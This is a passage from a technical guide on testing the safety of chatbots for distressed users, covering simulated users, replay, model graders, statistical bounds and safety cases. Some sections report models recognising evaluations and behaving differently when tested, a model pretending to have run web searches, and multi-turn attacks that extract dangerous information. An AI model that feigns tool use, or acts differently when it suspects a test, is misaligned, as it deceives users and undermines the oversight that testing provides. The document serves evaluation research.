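For example, if people showed annoyance in 20 percent of conversations and a simulated user did so in 5 percent, the score would be 40. The researchers averaged such scores separately for communication style, sharing information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors. They combined these four averages with two measures of how closely task results and satisfaction ratings matched those of people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0.

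The simulated users were more cooperative than real people and varied less. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and tended to change course quietly when the assistant made a mistake, whereas real people pushed back. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones.

How closely a simulated user must resemble a real one depends on the hazard. When GPT-4o played the customer, the assistant's success rates differed from its rates with people by about 10 percentage points on average, not much more than the 8-point difference between groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. It might be good enough for testing whether an assistant changes a booking correctly, but it would be a poor choice when the hazard depends on how a distressed person phrases things. A simulated user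 who says "I am having suicidal thoughts" makes the test too easy. The chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested often missed indirect signs.

A more capable model does not reliably simulate users more realistically, and special training may not help either. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes UserLM, a model trained on the user's side of real chats, as more realistic than ordinary models told to play a user. But in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM scored 62.0, well below the 72.1 of GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model. The two tests used different tasks, free chat and role-playing an airline customer. A team therefore has to compare its simulated users with its own customers, or at least with people playing them.

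### Human testers

Human testers can be crowdworkers, actors, clinicians or people who have experienced the problem in question. Zhou and colleagues used crowdworkers aged 18 to 80, who received a customer's goal and rules for the role, talked to the assistant, and then filled in a survey. Covering each of the 165 tasks three times took 451 people. Repeating this for every new version of a product would be slow and expensive.

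Tests with human participants can support claims about whether people understand the assistant, complete their task and find it tolerable to use. They also show where cheaper tests give wrong results. Suppose clinicians playing users find that the assistant mishandles 6 percent of disclosures, while tests with simulated users give a figure of 1 percent. The team shouldn't use the lower figure in its release decision until it understands why the two figures differ.

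Tests with people playing a role can mislead too. A crowdworker asked to book a flight to Seattle doesn't need the flight, so they lose nothing by giving up. For the invented assistant, asking people in crisis to test an unreleased product would be unethical, so the testers have to act. Medical schools face the same problem. Morrin and colleagues point out that these schools assess trainee doctors in live conversations with trained actors, typically over dozens of turns, and look at the whole interview, not just the last sentence.

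### Replaying real conversations

Replay doesn't require anyone to play the user. The tester takes real conversations with the current version, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new version write the next reply. The tester then uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new version will misbehave after release.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The conversations came only from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying information. After each release, the same graders scored real traffic so the researchers could check their forecasts. They studied three of the releases retrospectively, but fixed their forecasts for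 GPT-5.4 before seeing the results.

Replay was right 92 percent of the time about whether the rate of a given kind of banned content, such as sexual material, would rise or fall, counting only kinds whose rate changed by at least half. On the same comparison, OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. When other misbehaviour was included, such as deceiving users about tools, replay was right 84 percent of the time.

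Replay had less of an advantage when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming each rate would stay the same. Some of its forecasts were also far off. The largest error was for a behavior in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. A team that uses replay should therefore first try it on the current version and check that the result matches the known rate in real use.

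Replay can test the new version 60 turns into a real conversation by generating only one reply. But the earlier replies came from the old version, so replay won't show a small mistake that the new version would have made at turn 10 and built on later. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but they were forecasting overall rates in ordinary traffic, not looking for drift in particular conversations.

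A random sample can also miss rare failures. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The team can find many more relevant cases by selecting conversations in which users disclose suicidal thoughts, but it would then be measuring the failure rate among those conversations, not among all conversations.

A company with a new product has no old conversations to replay, and outside testers rarely have access to any, but both can use public collections. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. These forecasts are accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, but testers can learn little from general chats about, for example,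 a pharmacy's customers.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when the conversation looks like a test. To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

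A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition, so the researchers also looked for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from tests for scheming and cheating, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. In replayed conversations, rates of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. According to a monitoring model, reasoning about being evaluated also affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the scheming and cheating tests than in replayed conversations.

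None of these standard tests involved a distressed user in a long chat, so a test for the invented assistant might be harder or easier to recognise as a test. The team can find out by mixing simulated transcripts with real ones and asking a model to sort them. OpenAI used a similar check to improve its simulation of coding tools. At first, a model shown a real ending and a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching code and other records, this rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing.

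### When the tested system is not the released one

The most avoidable error is testing a different configuration from the one customers will use. In October 2026 Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, published the results of asking seven AI services questions about the midterm elections, taken from popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or wrong. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

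NPR reported on the test in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which programmers connect to the model directly. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface. If that is right, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Publishing Claude's error rates on both interfaces, for the same questions on the same day, would show whether it is.

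Developers' own tests can have the same gap. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported simulated multi-turn conversations in which people tried to use Claude to manipulate public opinion, for example through fake personas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. Anthropic said the released models also run with monitoring and standing instructions. The figures therefore seem to describe the models without those protections, and readers can't tell from them how safe the finished product is.

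A company might also make the opposite error by testing its own app with a crisis-line filter on, then selling the same model to other businesses without it. For a release decision, the team should test the complete product through the interface customers will use, in every language the product offers, and with realistic content in its memory. The team can also run some tests with the filter off to learn what would happen if it failed.

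### Limited field trials and harm that builds slowly

In a limited field trial, the company releases the system to a small group of consenting users, monitors it closely, and decides in advance which events will stop the trial. The users have real goals and problems, and the product runs as it will after release. The trial takes a lot of staff time because people have to read conversations, respond to emergencies and follow up with users, and any failure can hurt somebody. It should therefore come after tests that take less work and carry less risk.

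A small trial can be falsely reassuring about rare hazards. At the assumed rate of one disclosure in 1,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations will include about ten disclosures. The invented company needs 299 disclosures for its 1 percent limit, which would take about 300,000 conversations. Volunteers may also be healthier or more at ease with technology than the people who will use the product later.

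Field trials are still necessary for some claims because certain harms do not appear in any single reply. Morrin and colleagues argue that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Others may use the chatbot compulsively, sleep badly or withdraw from friends and family, even though every message would pass a safety check. They compare grading only the chatbot's worst outputs to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who already have jaundice.

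For example, a user might talk to the invented assistant until three in the morning, night after night, about a falling-out with a sister. Each reply is kind and sensible, but after a month the user has stopped sleeping properly and no longer speaks to the sister. A five-turn test would miss this, and so would a 50-turn test that graded each reply separately. Graders could look for changes over the whole conversation, such as growing certainty, or record how many turns pass before the first warning sign. But Morrin and colleagues stress that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, so the team also has to ask users how they are doing. The paper suggests measuring how certain users feel, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night.

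Simulation can do part of this testing. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) paired simulated patients with AI therapists for up to four sessions and also simulated events in the patients' lives between sessions. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because many of the simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide. The study included a deliberately harmful therapist to check that the method could detect one, and this therapist did have more dropouts and bad outcomes. Yet it also had fewer recorded self-harm crises than the ordinary therapists, possibly because patients who leave early have fewer sessions in which to report one. A company that counted only crises might have chosen the harmful therapist. Such simulations can help compare systems and expose misleading measures, but they cannot establish how many real people would be hurt.

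In a field trial, slow harm is hard to attribute to the assistant because some users would have got worse anyway. The company needs a comparison group, such as similar people who get access a few months later, and needs to follow both groups long enough for the harm to develop.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim the team wants to make | Most suitable test | What to check before relying on it |
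|---|---|---|
| The new version handles known cases no worse than the old one | Fixed scripts, with some kept private | Whether developers have trained the model on the scripts |
| The assistant handles a particular hazard late in a long conversation | Simulated users based on the hazard log, at lengths taken from real logs | Whether human testers find similar failure rates |
| Safeguards hold when a user keeps pushing | A persistent simulated user | Whether anyone is presenting this worst-case rate as the everyday rate |
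| People understand the assistant and can get the help they need | Human testers | Whether people playing a role behave like real customers |
| A known kind of misbehaviour will become rarer after release | Replay of recent real conversations | Whether replaying the current version reproduces its known rate |
| The finished product is as safe as its test results suggest | Tests through the customer's interface, with all filters, tools and memory | Whether any setting changed between testing and release |
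| Regular use does not harm people over weeks or months | A field trial that follows users and a comparison group | Whether the trial is long enough and includes vulnerable users |
| A catastrophic failure happens less than once in 10 million conversations | No single test; targeted tests combined with evidence about the system's design | Whether the argument still holds if one safeguard fails |

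## Scoring conversations and estimating the failure rate

Once the invented company has run its test conversations, it needs a failure rate to compare with its 1 percent limit. The result depends on what the company counts as one failure, how often its grader is wrong, and how closely the test conversations resemble one another.

### What counts as one failure

Suppose the assistant gives 20 replies in each of 100 test conversations. In five conversations, one reply dismisses the user's disclosure. In two others, every reply is acceptable on its own, but the assistant never offers human help. Scoring each reply separately gives five failures in 2,000 replies, or 0.25 percent. If one failed reply fails the whole conversation, the rate is 5 percent. If the grader judges each conversation as a whole and also notices the missing offers of help, the rate is 7 percent.

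Turn scores help developers find where a conversation went wrong, but they make a poor release criterion. The company could halve its failure rate per turn by adding 20 harmless replies about train tickets to every conversation, and just as many users would get a bad answer. Small failure rates per turn also add up. If every reply has at least a 99.9 percent chance of being safe, whatever came before it, the chance that 40 replies are all safe is at least 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96 percent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that this guarantee weakens exponentially as conversations get longer, and derives a tighter one by grouping turns with similar meanings and treating moves between groups separately.

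Scoring a conversation by its worst turn suits things the assistant must never do, such as encouraging self-harm, but it misses harm that builds up over several replies, which *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls conversational risk accumulation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply that is harmless once can be harmful when a chatbot keeps repeating it to someone at risk. The invented assistant must complete three steps before changing the subject, so its grader has to read the whole conversation.

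Published results sometimes mix up units, such as prompts and responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts that had produced a harmful response. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

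The same problem affects estimates of how often a hazard arises. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal intent among 0.15 percent of weekly users but in 0.05 percent of messages, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). The invented company's hazard log uses a rate per conversation, so the company can't use either figure directly.

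### Checking a model grader against experts

People cannot read thousands of transcripts for every new version, so teams often use a language model as the grader. They need to know how often the grader is right. For example, VERA-MH is an open-source evaluation of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and its developers compared its grader with clinicians.

In the current version, a language model plays 100 personas in two conversations each, with up to 30 turns. Thirty personas are at high risk, 30 at medium risk and 30 at low risk. The other 10 have no risk and serve as controls. A second model grades each conversation in five areas by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. In each area, it checks for the most serious failure first, and the first failure it finds determines the rating. The rating is "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" or, if the conversation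 contains no risk, "not relevant". Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one chatbot costs about $220.

The grader receives only the chatbot's text and scores each conversation separately, so the invented company would have to add its own tests of the assistant's memory and crisis-line filter.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports the comparison with clinicians, which used an earlier version with ten personas. Three of six clinicians independently rated each of 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and the majority rating became the reference. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

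α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and GPT-4o, acting as the grader, scored 0.81 against their majority rating. The clinicians all worked for the company that developed VERA-MH and had trained together, so outside clinicians might agree less.

The first grading model had done much worse. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), it agreed with clinicians on only 41 to 60 percent of ratings, depending on the area. But the clinicians agreed with one another on only 36 to 48 percent, so the scoring guide was probably part of the problem. The developers later broke the guide into narrow questions, which made both the clinicians and the model more consistent.

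A grader can agree with experts on almost every conversation and still not be good enough for a release decision. If 10 of 1,000 conversations are failures, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 99 percent of the time but catches none of the failures. The team should therefore also measure sensitivity, the share of real failures that the grader catches, and specificity, the share of acceptable conversations that it passes.

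Among the four models tested as the VERA-MH grader, sensitivity to high potential for harm ranged from 77.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.9 percent for GPT-5.2. But Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the clinicians, at 0.82. A team that chose its grader by agreement would have picked the one that missed the most failures, although the differences in agreement were small.

The published counts imply a specificity of about 94 percent for GPT-4o. Individual clinicians gave roughly 870 ratings of "best practice" or "suboptimal", and GPT-4o gave a rating of "high potential for harm" in 53 of those cases. These figures describe single ratings, and each conversation has five. A company that fails a conversation for a serious problem in any area has to measure sensitivity and specificity again for whole conversations.

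Having the same model grade a conversation several times adds little information. In the VERA-MH study, each model almost always repeated its ratings (alpha of 0.92 to 0.98), so it presumably repeated its mistakes too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on another benchmark that ten ratings from one model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

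### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The failure rate a grader reports includes the real failures it catches and the good conversations it wrongly fails. If the true rate is θ, then

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose the grader fails 2 percent of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3 percent. Out of 10,000 conversations, about 127 would be real failures. The grader would catch 101 of them and wrongly fail 99 good conversations. Clinicians could read all 200 and remove the false alarms, but they would not see the 26 or so failures that the grader had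 passed.

When failures are rare, a small error in specificity can make the estimate badly wrong. A grader with 94 percent specificity would wrongly fail about 6 percent of good conversations, three times the observed rate in this example. The formula then gives a true rate of about −5 percent, which is impossible. The grader's specificity on these conversations must be higher than 94 percent, unless the low count is due to chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the correction divides by that number.

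Sensitivity and specificity are estimates, so the corrected rate needs a wider interval than the observed one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to calculate this interval. In the study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On a set with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new sample of papers, kept all the pairs from each paper together, and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity that reflected the small number of checks. They used the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. A chatbot tester can do the same with scenarios instead of papers.

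The correction also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the new version as it was on the conversations that experts checked, which may not be true when the model changes. With GPT-4o as the grader, agreement with the VERA-MH clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. Experts should therefore label a fresh sample after a change of model.

### What no failures in 1,000 conversations can show

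Suppose the invented company writes 50 scenarios, runs each 20 times, and its grader finds no failures. If the 1,000 conversations were independent, the 95 percent upper bound *u* would be the failure rate at which a clean result had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *u*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *u* ≈ 0.3 percent.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of conversations.

But the 20 runs of one scenario resemble one another, and the within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how closely. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between groups, which here are scenarios. For *n* conversations with *m* runs of each scenario,

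effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.2, the company's 1,000 conversations are equivalent to 1,000/4.8, or about 208, independent ones. The upper bound rises to 1.4 percent, so the assistant misses the 1 percent criterion. If the company ran 200 scenarios five times each, the 1,000 conversations would be equivalent to 1,000/1.8, or about 556, independent ones, and the upper bound would be 0.54 percent.

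The grader may also have missed some failures. If it catches 80 percent of all failures, the company should divide the bound by 0.80. For the second design, this gives 0.67 percent, which still passes.

| Test with no observed failures | Effective sample size | Upper bound | Upper bound if the grader catches 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios, run once each | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
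| 200 scenarios, run 5 times each | 556 | 0.54% | 0.67% |
| 50 scenarios, run 20 times each | 208 | 1.4% | 1.8% |

More repeats would not make the smallest set of scenarios sufficient. At a correlation of 0.2, a scenario can never count as more than 1/0.2 = 5 independent conversations, however often the company runs it. Fifty scenarios therefore count as at most 250, so the bound cannot fall below 1.2 percent. The company would do better to pay clinicians to write more scenarios, provided the new ones are not just rewordings of the same few stories.

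Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in this way is only an approximation, and recommends methods that model the correlation directly. One is a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate. With the same correlation of 0.2 and before any allowance for the grader, it gives bounds of about 0.42 percent for 200 scenarios and 0.79 percent for 50. The set of 200 passes under both methods, but the set of 50 passes under only one. The company should choose its method before testing, so that it can't pick the one that gives a pass.

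The company cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures. If every conversation passes, the results do not vary between scenarios or within them, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. The estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier version that failed more often, a test with the safety filter off, or published research.

Published figures suggest that a correlation of 0.2 may be optimistic. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 when models repeatedly attempted the same coding problems. The correlation may be different for conversations about suicide, but if it were 0.6, the invented company's bound for 200 scenarios would be about 1.3 percent after allowing for the grader, and the assistant would fail. The assistant passes only if the correlation is below about 0.42, and the company should report that threshold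 alongside the result.

The grader's 80 percent sensitivity is uncertain too. If it came from catching 40 of 50 known failures, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66 percent. Allowing for uncertainty in both the failure rate and the sensitivity, at 95 percent confidence overall, raises the bound from 0.67 percent to just under 1 percent, so the assistant would still pass, but barely.

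### Turning rates into numbers of people

On a service with 100,000 such conversations a week, a bound of 0.67 percent allows up to 670 weekly failures. That volume is realistic for the largest services, since OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. The invented company expects 1,000 disclosures a month, so its bound allows about seven failures a month.

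Rarer failures need larger tests. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent conversations without a failure. The largest of eight well-known test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts has an 81 percent chance of giving none in a test of that size.

Tests that find no failures are still useful when the failure is fairly common. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. Kaur calculates that 520 independent prompts without a failure multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

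Comparing two versions usually takes more conversations than checking one version against a limit. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The two constants correspond to a 5 percent two-sided test and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent takes about 7,700 conversations per version, before any allowance for repeated scenarios. With 1,000 independent conversations per version, a company would detect the rise only about one time in six. Running both versions on the same scenarios can reduce the number of conversations needed, because a difficult scenario then affects both versions.

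### Certifying a defined set of conversations

An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the kind of conversations the team sampled. C3LLM, a method presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, requires the team to define these conversations mathematically. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used it in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* to estimate how often attackers could get dangerous information out of six models.

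The researchers began with a harmful goal, such as learning to build an explosive, and had language models write less harmful questions about related people or books. One question might be about Alfred Nobel's main contribution to history. They kept 100 questions per goal and made each one a point in a graph, linking pairs that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A test conversation is a sequence of questions from the graph, with no repeats.

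A Markov process then assigns a probability to each sequence. It picks the next question using only the current question and the list of those already used. When it builds the sequence from the start, the probability of asking questions *v*₀ to *v*ₙ₋₁ is proportional to

Pr(*v*₀) × Pr(*v*₁ | *v*₀) × … × Pr(*v*ₙ₋₁ | *v*ₙ₋₂, questions already used).

The researchers tried four rules for choosing questions:

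- **Random:** pick any unused question, and sometimes add text designed to defeat the model's safeguards.
- **Path:** follow the links between related questions.
- **Path to a target:** follow the links, but end on a question close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** favour questions closer to the goal after the model answers, and less harmful ones after it refuses.

For each goal and rule, they drew 50 conversations at random. GPT-4o checked whether any reply revealed the dangerous information, so this is worst-turn scoring. They then calculated a 95 percent confidence interval from the number of failures, using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation for pass-or-fail results. The certificate states that, with 95 percent confidence, the chance of failure in a new conversation drawn by the same rule lies within that interval.

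DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with a median interval of 72 to 94 percent across the cybercrime goals under the random rule. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval on chemical and biological goals was 0.1 to 10.6 percent under every rule. On cybercrime, however, Claude's interval depended on the rule for choosing questions. It was 2.8 to 20.5 percent under the random rule and 19.5 to 46.7 percent under the adaptive one.

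The certificate therefore can't be a general safety rating. It covers only questions in the graph, and real attackers may choose questions in ways that none of the four rules imitates. More generally, Kaur points out that a system could fail only on conversations that are very rare in the test but very common in real use. No number of clean tests rules this out unless the team can also show that the test conversations resemble real ones. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covered ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks.

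The sample size also limits what the certificates can show. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the interval reaches 7.1 percent, so this set-up could not show that the invented company's failure rate is within its 1 percent limit. The company could use the same method with more samples and a graph of things distressed users say, but the messages would come from a fixed list, so the test would share the main weakness of fixed scripts.

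### Reweighting deliberately hard tests

Difficult conversations are far more common in many tests than in real use. In a document about GPT-5.1, OpenAI says its pre-release tests focus on conversations close to a "worst case", which are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. A 5 percent failure rate on such a test does not mean that 5 percent of real conversations go wrong.

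If the team knows how common each kind of conversation is in real use, it can reweight the results. Suppose half of the invented company's test users disclose suicidal thoughts directly and half only hint at them. The assistant fails 0.2 percent of the direct cases and 4 percent of the indirect ones, an average of 2.1 percent. If logs show that only one in ten real disclosures is indirect, the estimated real rate is

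0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58 percent.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 500 conversations of each kind, these weights reduce 1,000 independent conversations to an effective sample size of about 610. The weights can also be wrong, especially if the software that searches the logs overlooks indirect disclosures. In that case the company would give the worst results too little weight. It should therefore also publish the separate failure rate for indirect disclosures. Users who make them face a rate of 4 percent, well above the average of 0.58 percent.

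When nobody knows how often a type of conversation occurs, as with OpenAI's long conversations seeded with bad replies, the team has no sound basis for weighting it and should report the result as a stress test.

### Testing until the system passes

If a test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, that figure applies only when the team runs the test once. Suppose an assistant fails 1 percent of conversations, and the company requires 299 independent conversations without a failure. The assistant has about a 5 percent chance of passing on a single attempt. If the company makes a small change that doesn't affect the failure rate after each failed attempt, then tries again with new conversations, the assistant has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

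The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts in advance and make each one stricter. If the company allows five attempts, each can have at most a 1 percent chance of wrongly passing the assistant, which requires 459 conversations without a failure. The company should also use new scenarios after each fix, because developers may have repaired only the cases they saw. And it has to record the failed attempts, or nobody reading the final result will know about them.

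A team that also wants to check results as they arrive and stop early can use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis. The invented company could start with one imaginary dollar and bet against the hypothesis that its failure rate is 1 percent or more. If it hopes that the real rate is 0.2 percent, each pass multiplies its money by 0.998/0.99 and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or one fifth.

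If the failure rate is 1 percent or more, the chance that the money ever grows from $1 to $20 is at most one in 20, however often the company checks. It takes about 370 independent conversations to reach $20 with no failures, and about 570 with one. Both are more than the 299 that a single fixed test needs, but one failure doesn't end the test, and the company can keep testing without invalidating the result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to audits in which testers choose the next cases as they go. The guarantee covers one unchanged version, so the company has to start again from $1 if it modifies the assistant.

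### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers are trying to estimate the rate of very rare failures without running hundreds of thousands of ordinary tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much a small test can miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

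Their solution is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe copy, draw answers from the copy, and then correct for having made bad answers more likely. For *k* sampled answers *x*ᵢ, the estimate is

(1/*k*) Σᵢ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ),

where *p* is the original model's probability of giving that answer, *q* is the copy's probability, and *h* is 1 if a grader calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose one in five of the copy's answers is harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

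On these requests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the tests covered single replies from fairly small models, and the method requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues give a formula for whole conversations that multiplies the probability ratios across turns, but they haven't tested it.

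The copy also has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces. For example, a copy that readily describes suicide methods could help estimate how often the invented assistant does so, but it might reveal little about how often the assistant ignores a hint.

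Two other approaches do not use an unsafe copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but regularly shifts effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. If one answer in 100 reaches a worrying stage, and one in 1,000 of those fails, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. The paper deals with rates as low as 1 in a billion.

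Forecasting from test results to real use needs one more step, because some requests are much riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance that each test query would produce a particular bad behaviour. They found that the highest of these chances grew predictably as they added queries, and could forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. In Angell and colleagues' version, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a risk above some level τ is

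1 − Pr(risk of one query ≤ τ)ⁿ.

If one query in 10,000 has more than a 10 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, a service that receives 50,000 queries has about a 99 percent chance of receiving at least one such query.

Angell and colleagues checked this with 7,725 reworded requests, using 30 percent of them to forecast the worst risks in the other 70 percent. The forecasts were accurate, but both groups came from the same rewording process, and real users can make kinds of requests that no tester thought of. Small changes in wording also had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully, but a rewording with the same meaning raised it to 19 percent.

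## Building a safety case from test results

The invented company has run 200 scenarios five times each, and its grader found no failures. With a cautious allowance for the grader's mistakes, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under the 1 percent limit. The person deciding on the release did not run the tests and needs to know why that figure makes the assistant safe enough for people in a crisis. A safety case gives the reasons step by step, so that a reader who disagrees can point to the step they doubt.

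### Two notations, and what Assurance 2.0 adds

Engineers can write a safety case as ordinary text, but long ones are hard to check, so many people draw the argument as a diagram. A widely used notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a York doctoral thesis, used it for a prototype chatbot that calculates insulin doses for patients with gestational diabetes. The diagram has four main elements:

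- A **goal** is a claim. The top goal is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for calculating a patient's total daily insulin dose.
- A **strategy** explains how the author divides a goal into smaller ones. Aftab takes each hazard in turn, so the next goals concern giving a wrong dose and giving no dose.
- **Context** sets the limits of a claim. This one covers only text chats with these patients about their dose.
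- A **solution** is the evidence for a goal at the bottom of the diagram, such as a test report.

An arrow with a solid head means that one element supports another, and an arrow with a hollow head links a goal to its context. Authors can also mark assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means that nobody has argued for it yet. Aftab left a hollow diamond under the goal about handling uncertainty in what the patient meant. Such a gap is much easier to see in a diagram than in forty pages of text.

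The other common notation is Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE). The argument explains why some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes it as a bridging rule. For example, the claim might be that the assistant offers human help after a disclosure, and the evidence might be 1,000 graded transcripts. The argument would be that the grader reliably notices when an offer is missing. If the safety case left this argument out, a reader might not think to question the grader.

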